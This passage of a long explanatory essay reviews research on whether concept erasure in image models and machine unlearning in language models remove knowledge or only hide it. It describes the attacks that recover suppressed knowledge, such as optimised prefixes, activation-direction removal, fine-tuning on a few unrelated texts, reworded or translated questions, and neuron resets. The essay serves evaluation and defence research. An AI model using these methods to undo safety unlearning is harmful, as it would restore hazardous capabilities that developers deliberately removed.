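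The team reports the erasure rate, the share of images in which the classifier does not detect Van Gogh. For the original model it is 0%.

| Erased model | Erasure rate before training | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 92% | 72.5% |
| CeFlune | 99% | 0% |
| ESD | 90% | between 1.5% and 18.5% |
| ConceptPrune | 74.5% | between 1.5% and 18.5% |
| SPM | 53.5% | between 1.5% and 18.5% |
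| UCE | 43.5% | between 1.5% and 18.5% |

CeFlune, which had the lowest average in the five-attack test, had the best erasure before training and the worst after it. Its erasure was already down to 6.5% at step 50. The CeFlune paper presents this as potentially useful if the requirement to erase a concept changes, and a developer who keeps the weights private might agree. But once a checkpoint is published, anyone with a hundred pictures can fully recover Van Gogh.

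At 72.5%, AdvUnlearn kept far more of its erasure than the other five models. One likely reason is that the new add-on was in the U-Net while AdvUnlearn's changes are in the text encoder, so the add-on had to be trained on a distorted version of Van Gogh's name. A determined user could replace the encoder instead of training around it, so the result is little evidence of how AdvUnlearn would hold up against one.

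### Who ran the tests

So far, the robustness claims for PGU, CeFlune, BARRIER and S-GRACE rest only on the papers that introduced them. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) introduces S-GRACE, an adversarially trained method that erases a concept in four minutes. The paper claims the best robustness of any method at the time but concedes in its conclusion that S-GRACE remains vulnerable to Concept Inversion.

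Researchers other than the developers have tested AdvUnlearn, STEREO, Receler, AEGIS, SuMa, ConceptPrune and Meta-Unlearning, though Meta-Unlearning only in the PGU comparison. Many of these researchers were promoting their own defence and had little reason to spend time tuning a rival's code. Attack developers have the opposite incentive. The two groups' results can differ widely, as they did for Receler. In Aladawi and colleagues' test, a model from which Receler had erased golf balls still did not generate them after ten rounds of fine-tuning, but BEAP's prompts recovered them almost every time.

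## What does this record imply for removing knowledge from language models?

ESD, UCE and most other methods in the image record change a trained model so that it stops producing something it learned to produce. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, want to do the same with instructions for cyberattacks, private details about a person, or copyrighted text, and they call this machine unlearning. Erasure after training mostly hid concepts in image models, so unlearning may only hide knowledge in language models.

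Researchers have attacked unlearned language models directly, in ways that correspond closely to the attacks on erased image-model checkpoints. This evidence matters because an analogy between the two kinds of network would be weak evidence by itself. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that the main erasure methods for image models only separate a concept from its prompts, and uses it to support testing language models with full access to the weights.

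### Unlearning in a language model

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. To make it unlearn a subject, developers collect a forget set of texts on that subject and a retain set of texts on things the model should still handle. The simplest methods run ordinary training backwards on the forget set. Gradient difference, for example, minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

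where each term on the right measures how badly the model predicts that set, and $\alpha$ sets how much the retain set counts. Suppose both errors start at 2.0 and $\alpha = 1$, so the total is 0. If the forget error rises to 5.0 and the retain error to 2.5, the total falls to −2.5, and training favours the change. Nothing in the formula limits how far the forget error can rise, so methods of this kind can badly damage a model.

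Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a more stable version that penalises forget-set answers relative to a reference model. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) instead disturbs the model's activations in some layers when the text is hazardous, and is designed to keep them unchanged for other text.

The usual test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge without being dangerous themselves. It has 1,273 questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random scores about 25%.

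### One prefix for 1,273 questions

Łucki and colleagues attacked three versions of Zephyr-7B, an open language model. One was the public RMU checkpoint, and they trained the other two with NPO and DPO. DPO is a standard kind of safety training that teaches a model to refuse. The comparison with DPO matters because unlearning is supposed to offer more than refusal.

For their first attack, Łucki and colleagues adapted GCG, a program that searches for text that makes a model give a wanted answer. GCG had reportedly failed against RMU in earlier tests. They think it failed because RMU adds noise inside the model when the text looks hazardous, which disrupts the search. (Safe Latent Diffusion had obstructed prompt searches in a similar way.) They therefore searched for a prefix that would keep the model from detecting the hazardous subject.

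They also tried removing a direction from the model's activations. For each layer, they averaged the difference between the unlearned and original models' activations on forget-set questions, which gives a direction $\hat{d}$, scaled to length 1. While the unlearned model answers, the program removes the part of each activation $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

If $h$ is (2, 1) and $\hat{d}$ is (0.6, 0.8), the part of $h$ along $\hat{d}$ has length 2. Removing it leaves (0.8, −0.6) and doesn't change the weights.

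The table gives accuracy on the biology questions, in per cent. The original model scored 64.4%.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Optimised prefix | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Removing one direction per layer | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set texts | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set texts | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

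The prefix result is the closest counterpart to an adversarial prompt for an image model. Łucki and colleagues optimised the prefixes on six questions, but accuracy rose by 16 to 24 points across the whole benchmark. A short string tuned on six questions can't contain the answers to the other 1,267, so the answers must have come from the model.

Removing one direction per layer completely restored the RMU model, which suggests that RMU had added a disturbance on top of intact knowledge rather than deleting any of it.

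NPO resisted every attack better than refusal training did, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in it. But it also damaged the model more than RMU did. On a general test of 57 subjects (MMLU), the NPO model scored 52.1%, compared with 57.1% for RMU and 58.1% for the original. Similarly, the methods that best resisted recovery in image models often harmed the model's other abilities.

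### Asking the question another way

If rewording a prompt is enough to recover removed knowledge, attackers who can only type prompts need no optimisation. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (30 November 2026) publicised a stress test based on rewording. The full study is *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* by Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft.

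Gupta and colleagues used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. Because the authors are invented, a model can have learned about them only from the benchmark. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on all 200 authors and then made it unlearn two, which left 40 questions to attack. A second language model wrote prompts that wrapped each question in one of eight strategies, such as role play or an appeal to authority, and rewrote the prompts that failed. A third model scored how much of the correct answer each reply revealed, from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.2 counted as a success.

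Before the attacks, the unlearned models scored well on Forget Quality, which measures how closely an unlearned model resembles one trained without data on the two authors (1 is best). The other columns give attack success rates as percentages. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO, and AltPO also rewards plausible alternative answers.

| Method | Forget Quality | Direct wording | Multiple choice | Average of eight strategies |
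|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 77.5 | 47.5 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 80.0 | 50.0 | 74.7 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 80.0 | 45.0 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 82.5 | 70.0 | 84.3 |

The model that had unlearned nothing averaged 87.5%, so by this measure the unlearning hardly helped.

The measure favors the attacker, though. In their main example, the SimNPO model correctly gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author surnamed Al-Kuwaiti. "Al-Kuwaiti" is Arabic for "the Kuwaiti", so a model that was never trained on the biography might well guess the same. When a person checked ten replies without seeing the judge's scores, they disagreed with the judge on three. Two were plausible but wrong answers that the judge counted as leaks, and the third was a real leak that it missed.

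The comparison also lacks attack results for a model trained only on the other 198 authors, which would show how often guesses pass the threshold. Some indirect evidence suggests that easy guesses don't explain all the leakage. If they did, the same questions should leak from every model, but leakage scores for the same question and strategy correlated only weakly between methods, from −0.02 to 0.29. A noisy judge could also produce weak correlations, so the size of the true leak remains uncertain.

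Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them plainly. Only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) shared enough wording with the correct answer to count as leaks. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that a fact may seem forgotten in one language and still be recoverable in another, but this result gives that argument little support. However, the rate varied from 10% for German to zero for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. If the program compared replies with English answers, it would have scored a correct reply in Arabic script close to zero and missed the leak.

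A removed fact can also be reached through related facts. *ShadowBench* (2026) tests whether a model still makes indirect associations with a subject that has supposedly been removed. After NPO, the word overlap between Qwen3-8B's direct answers and the correct ones fell from 0.311 to 0.112, but the model still got 64.9% of the associations right. Its accuracy on a sanity check that should have stayed at 100% also fell, to 75.8%, so part of the loss was general damage. In Llama-3-8B, the three methods cut accuracy on the associations to between 35% and 40%, but accuracy on the sanity check fell to between 36.5% and 52%, which is closer to general damage than to the removal of one subject.

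Even deleting a fact perfectly might not be enough. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) finds that a model can often infer a removed fact from related facts that remain, including ones it holds with low confidence. There is a faint parallel in the image record, where a prompt could still produce *The Starry Night* after Van Gogh's style was erased. The problem should be worse for language models, because people build them partly to draw conclusions from related facts.

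### Fine-tuning on other facts

Łucki and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by fine-tuning on texts that did not contain the answers. Ten texts from the retain set raised the RMU model's accuracy from 29.9% to 61.6%. By the measure of recovery used earlier for image models, that is 92% of the lost accuracy, compared with 80% for refusal training and 66% for NPO. A thousand such texts restored all three models fully. Łucki and colleagues call the texts "unrelated", which is a little strong because the retain set covers subjects such as general biology. The texts are about as related to the test questions as golf clubs are to golf balls, and the outcome resembles concept resurgence.

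Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, made the same idea into a stricter test, and started by defining removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights after the original training, and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Removal means

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Take the founding year of the World Health Organization, which is 1948. Had it been 1949, the training texts would have given that year, and the trained weights would have come out slightly differently. After true removal, nobody could tell from the weights which of the two years was correct.

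Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They take a set of facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unconnected historical events, and make the model unlearn all of them. An attacker then retrains the model on four fifths of the facts (628 questions) and tests it on the remaining fifth (157). If the held-out answers come back, the retraining can't have taught them, so they were still in the weights. The recovery rate compares the unlearned model with the original after the same retraining:

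$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on held-out facts}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on held-out facts}}$$

They applied RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers to Llama 3 8B, at strengths that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%. The facts came from historical years, general exam questions, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The recovery rate was at least 88% in every case, so most of the knowledge had stayed. This rate slightly overstates the attack's success because guessing alone gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 60% and the unlearned one 53%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have regained 80% of the original's lead over guessing.

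The exception was facts that the model had learned late. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on randomly invented names and birthdays, then made it unlearn them. RMU still only hid the birthdays, but after either gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, not far above guessing. A control model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% on the held-out ones after retraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that a short extra round of fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse.

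Models also learn about TOFU's fictional authors in a late round of fine-tuning, so a good score on that benchmark may overstate how well a method would remove something learned in the main training. This difference matters for the image record too, because the erased concepts there all came from the main training.

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a failed attack doesn't prove removal, since a method could hide each fact in a different place. Their test also needs separate facts, so it can't be applied to a skill such as programming.

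### Answers that the model computes and then suppresses

Shi and colleagues recovered some erased concepts by changing an image model's activations. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked inside publicly released language models that had unlearned cybersecurity knowledge. Working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, they concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge.

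According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, some of the unlearned models scored close to 25% on the standard test, which asks a model to choose A, B, C or D. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the answers. Of the 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

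The methods suppressed answers in two ways. Some, including those that looked most successful on the standard test, had in effect trained a switch that cybersecurity text turns on, triggering a disturbance that scrambles the model's calculations. Others, including gradient ascent and NPO, left the calculation alone and blocked its result. With these methods, the correct answer seems to form in the middle layers and is then suppressed near the output by neurons that are active on all text and now fire 3 to 50 times as strongly.

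The nine models that didn't rank the correct answer first on most questions may not have lost the knowledge either. For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the correct answer came first on 32% to 47% of questions. Removing one direction from the activations, much as Łucki and colleagues had done, raised this to between 72% and 84%. In a few other models, resetting a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons put some suppressed answers back in first place.

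*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), which shares its main title with the 2025 work on inference from related facts, reaches a similar conclusion. For each layer, its method trains a small decoder on part of the forget set to write out answers from the model's internal state, then tests it on the rest. Across three benchmarks, the decoders could still extract the information. *Suppression is not Deletion* reports the same for models that write code. After these models had unlearned outdated commands, simple probes could still tell those commands from the current ones.

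Probes can also miss knowledge that a model still has. Deeb and Roger point out that simple probes on RMU models score poorly even though attackers can extract the knowledge with the right prompts. As with attacks on image models, a success is much more informative than a failure.

### Where pictures and facts differ

Relearning is better evidence that removed knowledge survives in language models than in image models, even though the image results suggested the inference. A few pictures can teach an image model a style, so a model that relearns a style may not have retained it. But ten general biology texts can't teach a language model the answers to hundreds of specialist questions. When training on such texts restores 92% of the lost accuracy, there is little doubt that the model still had the knowledge.

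Successful recovery is harder to establish for text than for images. An imitator only needs a picture that looks like a Van Gogh, which a classifier or a human can check, but an answer has to be true and useful to someone who doesn't already know it. Multiple-choice accuracy shows only that a model can pick the correct option. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) warns that such scores may reveal little about what an unlearned model writes freely. Łucki and colleagues found that some prefixes let the RMU model hold a normal conversation again, but its answers to the test questions were often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes that recovered the most test accuracy did not always make the model able to converse.

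This also means that an attacker often gains less from repeated tries with a language model. Someone who generates ten pictures can see which one shows a golf ball, but someone who gets ten different answers to a technical question can't easily tell which is correct unless they know enough not to need the model. A 30% success rate is therefore a bigger problem for an artist than for a developer trying to withhold a technical procedure. Private facts fall in between, since a person can often check an address or a phone number.

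Critics questioned the purpose of attacks on erased image models because most of these models have a public original. A company that unlearned something from a new language model before release would publish only the unlearned version, so this objection wouldn't apply and a successful recovery would matter much more. Many of the attacks would still be possible with the original kept private. Fine-tuning on ten general texts doesn't need it, and neither does Deeb and Roger's retraining. Łucki and colleagues' method of removing directions compares the two models, but they also developed a version that works without the original.

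The last difference seems at first to favour unlearning. ESD-x and UCE edit only the layers that carry the prompt into the picture, so the ability to draw unsurprisingly survived. In a language model, the question and the answer pass through the same layers. In the companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap found that facts are spread over many neurons. According to 新智元, making the model lose a fact required changing 44 to 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts they tested. An unlearning method that changes the whole network might therefore be expected to reach the knowledge itself.

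The training mostly left the knowledge in the language models and added something like a separate pathway, either a switch that responds to the subject or a block near the output. Łucki and colleagues suggest a plausible reason. When a method trains a model only on its outputs, any change that fixes the outputs is enough, and hiding an answer may take a smaller change than deleting it. The same reasoning applies to ESD and concept ablation, which train the model's noise predictions for the concept's name.

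True removal would probably also look different in a model's outputs. When the researchers switched off the neurons that help a model recall Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer. Lu and colleagues expected image models that had truly lost a concept to behave similarly.

### Does the test teach the answer?

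The main opponents of the inference are Feng, Xu and colleagues, some of them from the UK AI Security Institute. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), they examine attacks through the input and on the weights, and argue that many recovery tests add substantial new information to the model and so may re-teach what unlearning had removed. They also find that results vary a lot between tasks, so a method may seem to fail on one and succeed on another, and that measures such as multiple-choice accuracy can reflect superficial patterns.

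A recovery method can supply the knowledge it appears to recover, as *TINA+* showed when an attack drew Taylor Swift from a network with random weights. Some language-model results are open to the same objection. A model trained on forget-set texts until it answers forget-set questions may have learned the answers from those texts, so the result is weak evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning. The decoders in the 2026 *Do LLMs Really Forget?* could also have learned from the examples of the answers they were given. The objection is much weaker against Łucki and colleagues, who used ten retain-set texts, and weakest against Deeb and Roger, who chose facts that don't help with one another and included a model that had never learned the birthdays.

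Another objection is that these results concern particular methods, and a better one could still succeed. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, agree that current techniques consistently fail to remove dangerous knowledge. They attribute this to updates that disrupt general representations, which many subjects share. Their method finds the common directions in a model's activations and gradients, removes them from the update, and changes only what is specific to the unwanted facts. *Mechanistic Unlearning* reports that robustness depends strongly on which components of the model a developer edits, and also on how the developer finds them. Deeb and Roger's experiment with birthdays also shows that a model's weights can lose some facts.

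These are reasons to keep looking for better methods, but the image record is a reason to be cautious about new ones. AEGIS and ConceptPrune looked robust in their developers' tests but much less robust in other people's. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that no standard benchmark yet tests unlearned language models against attackers who hold the weights and adapt to the method. Until one exists, a developer's report that a method resists attack mostly covers the attacks that the developer thought of. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) extends WMDP with deliberate attempts to extract the unlearned information, and with harmless questions close to the forbidden subject to catch methods that succeed by refusing too much.

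The case for the inference is strong. Łucki and colleagues and Deeb and Roger found hidden knowledge with different tests on different models, and Shone and Dunlap then identified how some of the hiding works. In each case the attack supplied far less information than it recovered. I think the case no longer depends on image models and is strongest for knowledge from a model's main training.

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety does not strictly require removing information, because making it hard enough to reach could also prevent harm. They prefer removal because developers tend to overestimate how hard the information is to reach. Hiding information may well be useful for a model that runs only on a company's own computers, but it is far less useful once anyone can download the weights and fine-tune them.

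### Leaving the knowledge out

If developers can't reliably remove knowledge from a model, they can try to keep it out of the training data. Stability AI did this for nudity in Stable Diffusion 2.0, with disappointing results. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) got much better results with language models in *Deep Ignorance*.

They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each, and filtered out texts related to biological threats. A program first checked every document against a list of technical terms and kept those with fewer than two of the terms, which were more than 90% of the total. The strictest version of the filter dropped all the others. A looser version sent some of them to a small classifier, which judged whether the text was about biological threats or ordinary biology. Filtering took less than 1% as much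 computation as training.

The filtered models scored low on WMDP's biology questions and about as well as the unfiltered model on everything else. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on text about the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, or about 3,000 books at 100,000 tokens each. The filtered models showed "substantial resistance" throughout, though enough text would presumably teach any model the subject. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps or fewer. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering outperforms these safeguards by more than a factor of ten.

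Erasure was much easier to undo in image models, where a hundred pictures or a few minutes of training reversed many of the erasures. Part of the gap comes from the subject, since a painting style is easier to teach than a technical field. But on the same subject, language models with added safeguards lost their protection much sooner than the filtered ones, so leaving the texts out of the training data made a real difference.

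Filtering also has limits, because filtered models can still use dangerous information in the prompt, for example from a web search. O'Brien and colleagues found that Circuit Breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, helps against this. But none of their defences, alone or combined, withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then supplied the information in the prompt.

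The models were also small. O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until the unfiltered version reached 50% on the biology test, and did not try to match the best models of that size. A larger model might learn more from the few relevant texts that get past a filter. Filtering also requires the developer to choose the subject before training starts, so it can't help someone who later asks for their personal details to be removed.

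The filtered models can also serve as controls, which the image researchers mostly lacked. Each is a language model that never learned a subject, and it has an otherwise identical twin that did. Researchers can run the same attack on the filtered model and on an unlearned copy of its twin, then compare how much knowledge of the subject each model shows. This experiment could answer Feng and colleagues, and O'Brien and colleagues published their models partly to allow such comparisons.

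Anthropic and AE Studio have tried GRAM, a compromise between filtering and unlearning. It adds neurons to every layer of a language model and divides them into compartments, one for each kind of dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses. When the training text covers one of those subjects, training changes only the matching compartment. The developer can later delete any compartment before releasing the model, so training one model gives the effect of several filtered ones. The approach depends on the knowledge staying in its compartment, although facts normally spread through a network. Anthropic describes the results as preliminary, has not used GRAM in any of its products, and isn't sure that it ever will.
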